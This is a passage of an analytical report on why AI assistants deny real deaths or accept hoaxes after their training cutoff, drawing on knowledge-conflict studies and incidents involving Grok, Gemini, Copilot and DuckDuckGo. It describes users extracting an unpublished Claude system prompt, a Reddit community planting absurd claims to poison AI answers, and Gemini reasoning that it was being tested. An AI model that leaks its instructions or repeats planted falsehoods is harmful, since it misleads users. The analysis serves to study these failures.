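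A model trained to challenge premises more often, as these results might suggest, will also reject true ones if it checks them only against its parametric knowledge, as ChatGPT and Perplexity did with Maduro's capture. Gemini made the same mistake in June 2025 when asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction films, although two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

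### Pope Francis, five weeks after his death

The Gemini example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised the study with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In late May and early June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages, and journalists rated the answers.

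EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of 2,709 answers to the common questions had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was a serious problem in 31% and accuracy in 20%. The 20% is closer to a rate of false answers than the 45% is. The 45% is also not comparable with the Stanford-led audit's error rates, because the journalists judged whole written answers and the audit counted choices among five options.

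One of the questions was "Who is the Pope?" Francis had died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. More than five weeks after the death, three of the assistants still named Francis in at least one answer:

- Gemini, asked in Dutch, named Francis without citing anything and recommended looking for articles about him on the broadcaster's website.
- ChatGPT, asked in Swedish, cited a Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster that had asked the question. The page had nothing to do with the pope.
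- Copilot, asked in Dutch, cited Wikipedia's article on Francis, gave the date of his death and still called him the current pope.

Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led the searches away from better pages. The study doesn't report what share of the answers about the pope were wrong, and all four products have changed since. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes some questions individual broadcasters added.

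### Searching before every question about the present

A provider can tell a model to search every time, however confident it is. In *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), a copy that users extracted that spring, Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, and its confidence "is not an excuse to skip search". A later passage names deaths, elections and major incidents as events to look up before answering. It also requires a search for questions that sound settled but use the present tense.

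Anthropic has not published this rule. According to its *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with search turned off. The published version for the same model, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), gives different instructions for events after the cutoff.

Users usually get the unpublished parts by asking the model. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, describes getting Claude to list its tools and their descriptions this way. A model can make mistakes when it reproduces its instructions. This copy is also labelled as leaked on 22 April 2026, although its text gives the current date as 4 May. But long passages closely match the official prompt, including the reliable cutoff of January 2026, so the copy is probably close to what Anthropic used. The match cannot confirm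 the search rule itself.

The rule, if a model follows it, deals with the most basic routing error, which is to treat a well-remembered fact as current. It should help most with questions like "How old is he?" It would also have been the right rule in the Maduro case.

The rule applies only to factual questions, however, so a model asked for a birthday message to an elderly actor, or a speech introducing a retired senator, may write about a dead person in the present tense without searching. An instruction in a prompt also makes a search more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Software can make search compulsory, as it did in Wu and colleagues' work, but then the provider pays for every search, including those that make a good answer worse.

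The rule also cannot improve what a search finds. The chatbots in the Stanford-led audit had search switched on, and most of their errors came from retrieval. Search engines also return old pages. In the EBU and BBC study, Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A profile written before a person's death can mislead a model in the same way.

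A search-first rule might well have prevented Gemini's error about the pope, since Gemini cited no page. ChatGPT needed a better search, or a better choice among the results. Copilot had already retrieved the date of Francis's death, so searching for it again would not have helped.

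## Weighing a retrieved report against memory

Copilot's search found a page about Francis's death. The model made its error about the pope afterward, when it had to combine that page with years of training text that described him as pope.

Researchers have tested conflicts like this since at least 2021, mostly with questions about films, books and capital cities. Some models kept a memorised answer when the document in their context plainly gave another, while others accepted almost any sentence they were given. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from how the researchers wrote the documents, what else the context contained and what they told the model to do.

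### The standard experiment

The researchers first ask a model a question without any documents and record its answer. They then ask again with a document that supports a different answer, and count how often the model repeats its old answer, gives the document's answer or gives a third answer.

Many studies report a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = old answers / (old answers + document's answers)

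The ratio ignores answers that match neither the model's old answer nor the document's. A model that gives the old answer 10 times, the document's answer 10 times and something else 80 times has a ratio of 50%, the same as a model that gives the old answer half the time and the document's answer the other half.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) altered passages by swapping one name for another. In one passage, they replaced Germany with Taiwan as the country the United States declared war on in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". They trained versions of T5, a Google language model, and tested them on questions the models had answered correctly from the original passages. Models trained on Natural Questions, a general set of questions, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. Models trained on NewsQA, a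 set about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models gave the original answer more often.

In one model, this reliance on memory was mostly limited to answers that had appeared in its training set. Its memorisation ratio was 27% on new questions with such answers and 1.5% on other new questions. The swapped passages were also odd to read. People looking for the answer in them picked the intended one 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original passages.

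A year later, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, studied systems that read up to 100 passages and found instead that the best-performing ones relied mostly on the passages. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, puts the share of answers these systems gave from memory below 3.6% with 50 to 100 passages. Chen and colleagues also found that contradictions between sources barely changed how confident the models were. That would be a serious fault with deaths, since a model should become much less sure when one outlet reports a death and another denies it.

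### Convincing documents

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made the documents too easy to dismiss. When one altered sentence described London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." For comparison, the researchers had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting each rival answer. One passage described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and museums.

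Models that had resisted the swapped names accepted most of the fluent passages. When the context held two such passages and no opposing ones, ChatGPT chose their answer 96% of the time on PopQA, a set of questions about people, creative works and other named subjects. The figure was 91% for GPT-4 and 84% for Google's PaLM 2. These figures exclude cases where the model chose "uncertain". Because the team compared both kinds of document on the same models, the results are good evidence that coherence makes a large difference.

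Real obituaries are fluent and detailed, so these results suggest that a model will usually accept them, as well as well-written fakes.

### One obituary among old profiles

A web search for someone who died this week may return one obituary and several profiles from earlier years. Xie and colleagues tested something similar by mixing passages that supported the model's memory with passages that contradicted it. The table gives the memorisation ratio on PopQA for four of their models.

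| Model | 0 of 2 passages support memory | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4% | 30% | 43% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 50% | 65% | 91% |
| PaLM 2 | 16% | 16% | 57% | 70% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 22% | 58% | 73% |

A single supporting passage restored much of the models' earlier tendency to keep their memorised answers. GPT-4 kept its memorised answer half the time even when two out of three passages contradicted it. With one passage on each side, its ratio reached 80% for the most popular subjects. The order of the passages also mattered, though hardly at all for GPT-4. Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

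If old profiles act like supporting passages, a model could easily reject a single obituary among them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the passages in this experiment contradicted each other. Google DeepMind cannot have both Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean as its one chief scientist, so siding with the majority is a reasonable guess. But a profile from 2024 and an obituary from 2026 can both be true, however many profiles there are. A model can work this out from the dates, but it will get the answer wrong if it just counts pages.

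### Real documents that correct a mistake

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual design. They kept only questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, then gave it a real document containing the right answer. One model answered that the inventor Nikola Tesla had caught malaria in 1873, while the document gave the illness as cholera. This experiment is the closest of these to a true death report, because the text is genuine and the model should follow it.

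Across six sets of questions, the three main models kept their old answer in only 0.1–6.2% of cases. But they often replaced it with a new wrong answer. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral each did this about 21% of the time on average. With a report of a death, a model might similarly accept that the person has died but give the wrong date.

In the few cases where a model kept its old answer, the document was more likely to mention that answer. For example, one model had answered "Beyoncé" from memory when asked who the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show was. It gave the same answer after reading a document that named Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. For Llama 2 7B, the old answer appeared in 5–28% of all the documents, depending on the set of questions, but in 32–88% of those where the model kept that answer. Kortukov and colleagues call this effect parametric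 bias.

A document that names two performers is also harder to read than one that names only the right one, so the researchers edited the text to check what caused the errors. When they added the old answer after the passage under the label "Unrelated text", the rate at which Llama 2 7B kept that answer rose from 0.4% to 12% on one set of questions. Hiding the old answer where it occurred naturally lowered the rate by at most 1.8 percentage points and did not make the models more accurate overall, which suggests that some of these errors were ordinary misreading.

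Obituaries name the offices a person held, the company she ran and the town where she lived, often at much greater length than they describe the death. If a user asks what a woman who has died does for a living, and the model learned in training that she chairs a bank, that outdated answer probably appears in her obituary. Wikipedia's article on Francis likewise calls him pope throughout, and parametric bias may be why Copilot also called him pope.

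The bias should be weaker for the question "Is she alive?", because few obituaries contain a sentence that looks like the answer "yes". It should be strongest for questions that assume the person is living, such as "Who runs the bank?" These predictions are based on experiments on other subjects, with models released in 2023 and 2024. In the same study, the larger of two Llama 2 models was less easily misled by the added text.

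### Telling a good document from a bad one

*ClashEval* (2024) tests models on both correct and incorrect documents, which is necessary to see whether they can tell true reports from false ones. The table covers cases where either the model's memory or the document was right, but not both. The last column is the first column divided by the second.

| Model | Follows a correct document | Follows an incorrect document | Ratio |
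|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86% | 49% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% | 1.3 |

All five models scored between 84% and 90% when the document was right, but their scores differed much more when it was wrong. A test with only correct documents would have made GPT-4o look as good as Claude Opus.

Readers of the answer can treat the ratio as a likelihood ratio. When GPT-4o gave a document's answer instead of the one it had learned in training, the odds that the document was right rose by a factor of only 1.5, so its agreement was weak evidence.

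Reports of deaths after the training cutoff are likely to be harder still to assess. In these tests, a model could sometimes reject an incorrect document because it had learned the right answer in training. It can't have learned of a death after its cutoff, so it has to rely on things such as the report's source and details.

### What the instructions ask for

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts the same and changed the instructions. They chose questions with at least two acceptable answers and identified the one each model consistently gave. They then used three kinds of passage: one that supported the model's answer, one that made a plausible case for a different answer, and one that made an implausible case. If a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible alternative is the planet's gravity and an implausible one is a dance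 party.

When the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, a conflict between the passage and the models' memory made little difference. When told to answer only from the passage, all six models did worse if it contradicted their memory. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory.

The researchers also told the models to ignore the passage and answer only from memory. GPT-5.2 then gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage was an implausible contradiction, and only 33.7% when it was a plausible one. So the passage interfered with the model's answers even when it should have used only its memory, just as its memory had interfered when it should have used the passage.

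The fall to 33.7% shows how hard it was for GPT-5.2 to disregard a believable page. It doesn't mean the model was wrong about the world two times in three, because the rival answers were acceptable too. This weakness helps the user when the page is a genuine obituary, but it could produce a false death announcement when the page is a convincing hoax about an elderly politician.

Sun and colleagues also found that repeating a passage made models rely on it more, sometimes as much as adding an explanation did. In the errors that remained, the models favoured whichever answer appeared most often in the context. A search that returns ten copies of one death story could have the same effect.

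### Three situations, three results

Jeripity Venkata argues that the earlier studies disagree because they examined three different situations, or "regimes". In the simplest, the model is given only a document, and its response depends mainly on how coherent the document is. In the second, the context also contains the model's own answer, because the model has already stated it or another passage supports it, and the response depends mainly on how well the model learned the fact. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use, and they outweigh everything else.

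To test this, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions from PopQA, each with one sentence stating a rival answer, such as the name of a film's supposed director. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer. The last column comes from a 100-question test in which the instructions also warned that the document might contain errors.

| Model | Statement alone | After the model has answered: obscure subjects | After the model has answered: famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
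|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

The instructions had the largest effect of anything in the study. When they said to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. The effect was clearest in Gemini, which almost always followed the document by default, even on famous subjects, but resisted it when told to.

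The framework explains well why Longpre and colleagues' results differ from Xie and colleagues', mostly because Xie and colleagues had already shown the effect of coherence directly. Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence. The two figures the paper compares are also less precise than they appear. It says that Longpre and colleagues' models ignored the document about 47% of the time, but Longpre and colleagues report up to 20% on one set of questions and up to 75% on the other. The 96% figure for following fluent passages is for ChatGPT alone.

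The explanation of Chen and colleagues' low figure is weaker. Jeripity Venkata attributes it to the number of passages. Chen and colleagues emphasise the quality of the retrieval, and Longpre and colleagues also found that models relied less on memory when the passages used in training were more relevant. Both number and quality may matter, but these studies do not separate their effects.

The test in which the model had already answered also differed in wording. The user's second message began "New source disagrees", which the other versions did not include. The model might have resisted more because it had committed itself to an answer or because the user had pointed out a disagreement, though the paper attributes the extra resistance to the structure of the conversation.

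Still, in the first column, the models accepted a sentence with no source. If they treated deaths the same way, one unsourced sentence would be enough to make them say that a 31-year-old had died, although an anonymous post in the earlier example left the probability below 1%. They may not, because a sentence placed directly before a question can look like a reading exercise, and a model that answers from it is not necessarily expressing confidence that it is true.

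Jeripity Venkata suggests protecting models from planted misinformation by telling them to check claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge. This might help with events before the training cutoff, but a model has no knowledge of a death that happened afterward, and if it took the instruction literally, it would deny the death. It would be safer to tell the model to look for a second source.

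### Famous people and facts that change

Once a model had given its answer, it was less likely to change it if the subject was more famous. Jeripity Venkata measured fame by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For Claude, the estimated odds of following a contradicting document were about one-sixth as high for a subject with 100 times the page views of another.

A model that simply clings to well-learned facts will wrongly resist even well-sourced reports that a famous person has died. Fame alone is weak evidence of whether someone has died, but it makes a real death easier to confirm, because many outlets will report it independently. A model should therefore be quick to accept a well-sourced report that a former vice president has died. Some extra caution about a single anonymous post is reasonable, since hoaxers favour celebrities.

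The effect of fame varies between models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. In 17 of them, memorised answers were clearly more common for countries that people write about more often. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, the frequency of the country's name made no difference. The researchers suggest that a model trained on enough text may learn even rare facts firmly. They had to estimate the frequencies from other text because Qwen's training data is not public.

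Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but reliance differed greatly between model families. Post-training had no consistent effect. It reduced reliance on memory by an average of 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 models but increased it by 21 points in one version of Mistral's Ministral models. Some small models seemed receptive to documents only because they had never learned the fact.

The wording of the prompt could matter more than any of this. For one model, changing a plain question into a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" shifted the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. A result from a single phrasing is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in general. A model given an obituary may use it to answer some of the questions "Is he still alive?", "How old is he?" and "When did he die?" but answer others from memory.

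Researchers have also tested whether models more readily update facts that often change. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, built a dataset of facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Augenstein (2025), one of the researchers, reported in the keynote talk *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models were easier to persuade about facts that never change than about facts that change. A fact's tendency to change also predicted how strongly a model resisted persuasion better than the fact's popularity did.

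Jeripity Venkata measured change by counting edits to a subject's page on the database Wikidata, and found that popularity predicted resistance but the number of edits did not. The two results may both be right, because the PopQA questions mostly concern settled facts, such as who directed a film, and edits to a film's page rarely mean that its director has changed.

Whether someone is alive does not fit neatly into either group. It can change, but only once, and if the person died after the cutoff, the training text contains no sign of any change. It should therefore resemble a settled fact in training, which by Augenstein's account would make it easier to update. Who holds an office is different, because the training text names successive popes and prime ministers. Given reports of both, a model might therefore be more likely to say that Francis has died than that Leo XIV is pope. No result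 here tests that directly, though it would fit Copilot's answer.

### Accepting a report without mentioning the conflict

Most of these studies record only which answer the model gives. A user also needs to know that there was a conflict, particularly if the report may be false. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether five recent models point out such conflicts in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They took 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model could reliably answer, and had an AI model write documents supporting a wrong answer.

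In the multiple-choice version, which also used two older sets of questions, the models usually chose the document's answer on all but one set. Only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict, and GPT-5.4's did so most often. Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the model's own, correct answer.

In Gemini 3.5 Flash and two models with publicly available parameters, one from Qwen and one from DeepSeek, the conflict between the retrieved report and memory appeared more often in the reasoning than in the answers. Chat apps often hide that reasoning, so a user might see a confident statement but not the reason for doubt that the model generated just before it.

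The researchers also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the false document. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. False reports of deaths can be very plausible. A story that an 84-year-old former politician has died in hospital contains nothing a model could recognise as absurd, so it is the sort of claim that models in this study tended to repeat without flagging it.

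Mentioning the conflict between a reported death and the model's memory is useful even when the report is true. A model can report the death, name the source and add that the news is more recent than its training data, without treating the report as doubtful. Luo and colleagues gave the models no system prompt, so a commercial chatbot with instructions about recent events may do better or worse.

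### From invented facts to real deaths

None of these researchers set out to test whether a model will accept that a person has died. Most of them invented the answers that conflicted with the model's memory, so their numbers are hard to apply to real reports of deaths. A model is wrong to follow a document that says London is the capital of Poland, but right to follow a genuine obituary. Following the document 98% of the time could therefore be a sign of gullibility with invented answers and nearly perfect performance with genuine obituaries.

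Invented answers also tend to contradict memory that is still right. A model that remembers Paris as the capital of France has a good reason to reject a page that names Néma instead. But if a model remembers Dick Cheney as living, its memory was right for the period its training data covers, and the obituary reports a later event. Fouilhé and colleagues open with a later event of this kind, Argentina's loss of the football World Cup to Spain in 2026, but they tested facts that seldom change, such as capitals and company founders.

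Augenstein describes DRUID, a dataset of real claims paired with real evidence, and says that invented documents exaggerate how often models reject what they read. In DRUID, models made more use of pages from fact-checking sites, probably because such pages are direct and assertive, and used long documents less faithfully. A model may therefore use an obituary of several thousand words less faithfully than a hoax of two confident sentences.

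DRUID also suggests that conflicts between memory and retrieved pages are rare in ordinary use. But they are routine for deaths after the training cutoff, because any report that someone the model remembers has died will conflict with its memory.

The closest dataset on people's lives is *Who's Who* (2024), which uses real Wikipedia passages about different people or things that share a name. Its questions are about details that each of them has, such as occupation or date of birth, so a question can have several correct answers. This makes it useful for studying false death reports caused by confusing namesakes, which probably misled the BBC about Bill Bailey. But its conflicts are between passages about different people, so it doesn't test what a model does when a death report contradicts what it remembers about one person.

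A direct test would not be difficult to build. Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable cutoff was 22 months ago, and thousands of well-known people have died since. Researchers could give the model real obituaries for these people and fabricated ones for living people of similar age and fame, then measure how often it rejects the real ones and accepts the fabricated ones. They could then add old profiles to the context, change the order of the pages and vary the wording of the question. They would need to keep the fabricated obituaries off the public web to protect the living people.

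They would also need to mark the answers carefully. Many studies use a language model as the judge, and Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes marked answers by its own beliefs instead of by the answer key. One response matched the key, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because it also repeated the passage's dangerous advice about treating toothache. A judge whose training ended before a person's death could similarly mark a model down for correctly saying that the person had died.

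## True reports taken for fiction, and hoaxes taken for news

A model can weigh evidence sensibly and still reach the wrong conclusion because it has misjudged what kind of text it is reading. The same words are strong evidence of a death in a genuine news report but no evidence in a satirical article or a page that researchers invented for a test.

Suppose a page looks like a major news agency's report, and let *q* be the probability, after the model has read it, that it is genuine. If it isn't genuine, the probability of death stays where it was before. Then:

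P(death) = *q* × P(death given a genuine report) + (1 − *q*) × P(death before any report)

In the earlier example, an agency report raised the probability that a man of 31 had died from 0.22% to 95.6%. If a model assigns only a 10% chance that the report is genuine, the probability rises to just 9.8%. It would be 10.2% even if the agency never made mistakes, so the agency's record hardly matters once the model has classed the page as probably fiction.

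More pages help if the model judges each one separately, but if it treats the whole set of search results as invented, it can dismiss a hundred genuine reports as easily as one.

### The killing of Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025, a gunman shot and killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. Videos of the shooting spread on X, where users can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, and get a public reply. When one user asked whether Kirk could have survived, Grok answered that he "survives this one easily", according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*. Another user objected that Kirk had been shot in the neck, and Grok replied that the clip was a meme video with edited effects and showed no real event.

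The video was authentic. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, reports in *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) that Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed several of the clips and found no sign of tampering. It also quotes a reply in which Grok attributed the video to "a sarcasm account". If the account's usual tone led to the mistake, Grok gave that tone too much weight, because people who mostly post jokes also share real footage.

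One Grok reply mentioned that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed Kirk's death, but then described this as a meme that seemed to be satire about reactions to political violence. By the earlier figures for a man of 31, two independent agency reports would raise the odds of death to about 200,000 to 1, and the reply cited more confirmation than that.

Grok's later replies contradicted one another. Futurism, a technology news site, quotes one acknowledging that official statements had confirmed Kirk's death. By Thursday morning, another described him as "alive and active as of today" and claimed that Fox, CNN and the *New York Times* showed no such event. Engadget describes a reply from the same morning that accepted the killing but still mentioned an "unrelated" meme video. Perplexity's account on X also posted on Thursday that Kirk was still alive and that the post it was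 answering contained misinformation. Perplexity's chatbot later denied Maduro's capture in much the same way.

Grok posted these replies publicly to different people. Each reply had its own thread in context and probably its own search results, so a correction in one thread didn't affect replies in another. The quoted replies don't show how often Grok was wrong, because journalists chose the striking ones.

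Grok also made the opposite mistake about the same event, repeating a false accusation from an X account that impersonated a Fox affiliate in Reno. The account had named a 77-year-old retired Canadian banker as the gunman, but he was in Toronto at the time. In one reply, Grok attributed the claim to CNN, the *New York Times* and Fox News, none of which had reported it. Training Grok to trust posts less would have made this error less likely, but it would also have made Grok more likely to deny Kirk's death.

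Other chatbots kept denying the killing after the first confusion had passed. The browser company Brave offers an assistant called Leo, which can run models from several developers. A user reported in *Inaccurate information presented by Brave Leo AI*, a thread on Brave's support forum, that Leo denied the assassination when running a Claude Sonnet model. Brave replied that its team had reproduced the fault in the official Claude and Qwen chats, so Leo's own instructions are unlikely to be the main cause.

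Brave gave July 2025 as that Sonnet model's cutoff, two months before the killing. This explains why the model had no record of the killing, but Brave's team did not know why the models were "so 100% adamant" that the news was an error. Brave announced a small change to Leo's system prompt without describing it. It expected the problem to persist until developers updated their models, but such an update would not help with later deaths.

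### Gemini 3 and the wrong year

Google's Gemini 3 rejected evidence about the date. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried the model on 17 November 2025, a day before its release. The model insisted that the year was 2024, according to a TechCrunch article that Business Ghana republished. When Karpathy supplied news articles, images and Google search results, the model replied that he was trying to trick it and listed "dead giveaways" that it said showed the images were AI-generated.

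Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. With search on, Gemini found that the headlines were true and apologised, writing, "My internal clock was wrong." Without search, the model couldn't check the date, but that doesn't explain why it rejected the articles Karpathy had already put in its context.

The exchange suggests that the model gave more weight to pages from its search tool than to the same news from a user. But this was a single conversation, and turning on search also gave the model more pages to read. Some difference in weight is reasonable, since a user can fake a screenshot far more easily than a search engine's results.

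Search did not always lead models to accept true reports. In February 2026, another user published excerpts from the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro generated before its answers. Asked about an episode of Kirk's show that the vice president had hosted, the model found relevant pages but classed them as almost certainly simulated. It described a counterfactual world in which Trump had won the 2024 election, JD Vance was vice president and someone had assassinated Kirk. It treated the correct date in its instructions as further evidence that the scenario was made up.

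The model nevertheless planned to answer as though the pages were true, and its final answers were mostly reasonable. Someone who read only the answers would have seen nothing wrong. But this plan is unreliable. When the same user asked for the most surprising events of 2026, the model considered in its reasoning whether to present a forecast as current news. A model that does this could mix real deaths with imagined ones.

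Similar reports go back to Gemini 2.5. In *Time craziness from the past*, a March 2025 post on Google's developer forum, a user sent the model a screenshot of the day's date, and the model called it "hypothetical". A few days later, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* quoted reasoning in which the model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty computer clock. Futurism's *What Year Is It?* reported that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, denied that it was 2025. Google soon corrected the answer.

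The problem continued into 2026. In January, *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* described a model treating a 2026 date in a computer log as a bug. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reported the same confusion in Google's coding tool, although the Gemini website gave current links for the same task. That post does not identify the version, and none of these reports concerns Gemini 4, so they do not show whether Google has since fixed the fault.

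### Why a model might take news for fiction

The conservative outlet Blaze Media suggested two causes, sycophancy and information lag, in *AI chatbots share blame for confusion in wake of Charlie Kirk shooting*. Sycophancy means changing an answer to please the user. It is a poor explanation here, because Grok contradicted users who told it the shooting was real. Lag explains why a model has no information about an event, but not why it would call a report of that event satire. There are four more specific explanations, some better supported than others.

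*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's sense of the present by asking it what year it is and by having it continue phrases such as "In 2022 there". A model that treats 2022 as past will favour "was" or "were", and one that treats it as present or future will favour "is", "are" or "will". The year implied by the model's grammar is the first one for which the present and future forms are more likely. In 13 models that had not gone through post-training, this year differed from the true training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years.

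The stated year comes from post-training. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the post-training data of a small model, OLMo2-1B, its stated year was 2223. They also trained a version with the year in its system prompt, then changed that year to each of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the target 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by the model's grammar matched only 1.7% of the time. The table shows how often each of five other models matched the year in the prompt.

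| Model | Stated year matches | Year implied by grammar matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

A model can give today's date correctly and still use tenses that fit its training years. This may be what happened when Gemini had the right date in its instructions and treated pages from 2026 as coming from the future. The study's low scores exaggerate the difficulty for recent news, because most of the target years were decades away from the training data, while a chatbot usually has to adjust by only a year or two. The study also tested verb tense, not whether models accept news reports.

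A model may also be wrong about where its knowledge stops. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses questions about dated events to estimate that Grok 4's knowledge runs to late 2024, which agrees with xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. Grok 4 itself gave its cutoff as November 2023. A model that is wrong about its cutoff cannot tell which events its training should have covered.

If dates after the cutoff were enough to disrupt a model, the disruption should appear even in its answers to questions unrelated to time. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in six models' system prompts and tested them on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions. When they compared results for two dates from 2024 to 2026, typically 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the overall score typically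 changed by only 2.3 percentage points.

Two Llama models did much worse with dates far outside that range, such as 1963 or 3846. One model's score fell by as much as 36.5 points. Zahran and colleagues traced the Llama losses mostly to refusals triggered by the date. Both models have a training cutoff of December 2023, yet no date in 2024–2026 lowered either model's score by more than 6.2 points. A gap of a year or two between the cutoff and the given date therefore doesn't seem to disrupt these models in general. It could still matter when a page reports something surprising, a case these tests did not include.

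Developers sometimes want a model to reason as though a past date were the present, for example to test forecasts fairly. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) describes training material for this. A critic marks an answer wrong if it treats a later event, such as a death, as having already happened. A model that applied this lesson outside such exercises would deny real deaths that occurred after its training cutoff. Such training could therefore explain the failures, but there is no evidence that Google, xAI or Anthropic caused them this way.

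Ordinary training text could teach something similar. In a collection that ends in 2024, every page that describes 2026 as the present is fiction, a forecast or a mistake, so a model could learn that a 2026 date marks a page as unreal. That rule works for the training text but fails on every current news page after the model's release. It would explain why Gemini treated the correct date as a sign of fiction, although no experiment has tested this explanation.

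Gemini's reasoning in February 2026 explicitly included the suspicion that it was being tested. This suspicion has some basis, because researchers do give models invented documents, such as passages stating that a Mauritanian town is the capital of France. But the model mostly answered correctly despite its suspicion, so suspicion alone is not enough to make it deny a report. The written reasoning may also be a justification for doubt that arose in some other way.

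Web pages can contain hidden instructions meant to take control of a model that reads them, an attack called prompt injection. Training against such attacks might also make a model wary of anything strange in a retrieved page, including strange news. This is only a guess so far. A news report contains no instructions to the model, so good training against prompt injection shouldn't make the model distrust it. Jeripity Venkata's experiments also count against a general wariness, since five recent models accepted a single unsourced sentence 85–99% of the time.

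The products may have made the same error for different reasons. The date explanations fit Gemini best, because it repeatedly cited the year in its reasoning as grounds for doubt. They fit Grok less well, because its replies about Kirk emphasised humour and editing, and it had access to live posts about the event.

### The rabies hoax

In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which generates answers above the search engine's ordinary links, falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The answer also repeated an invented story involving Vance, who had supposedly died of rabies too, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an ABC News report about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies, which did not mention Trump.

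The joke came from r/poisonai, a Reddit community whose members post absurd claims in the hope that AI models will repeat them. The community began in January 2026 and had about 45,000 subscribers by June, according to the Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Vance's supposed death from rabies was a favourite subject. Members mourned him in the comments, and some complained that AI models were wrongly calling his death satire. A model that checked the comments for signs of a joke would have found people insisting that the death was real.

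The WKNA49 article added the claim that Kennedy had told Trump a bite from Vance would give him something like "superpowers". The site looked like a local West Virginia broadcaster's, and Tom's Guide called it an official news channel, so it could mislead people as well as models.

Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blames both the planted posts and the AI's tendency to combine unrelated sources. The ABC report was one of those unrelated sources. It was real news about a rabies death, so it made the answer look better supported, but it added no evidence about Trump.

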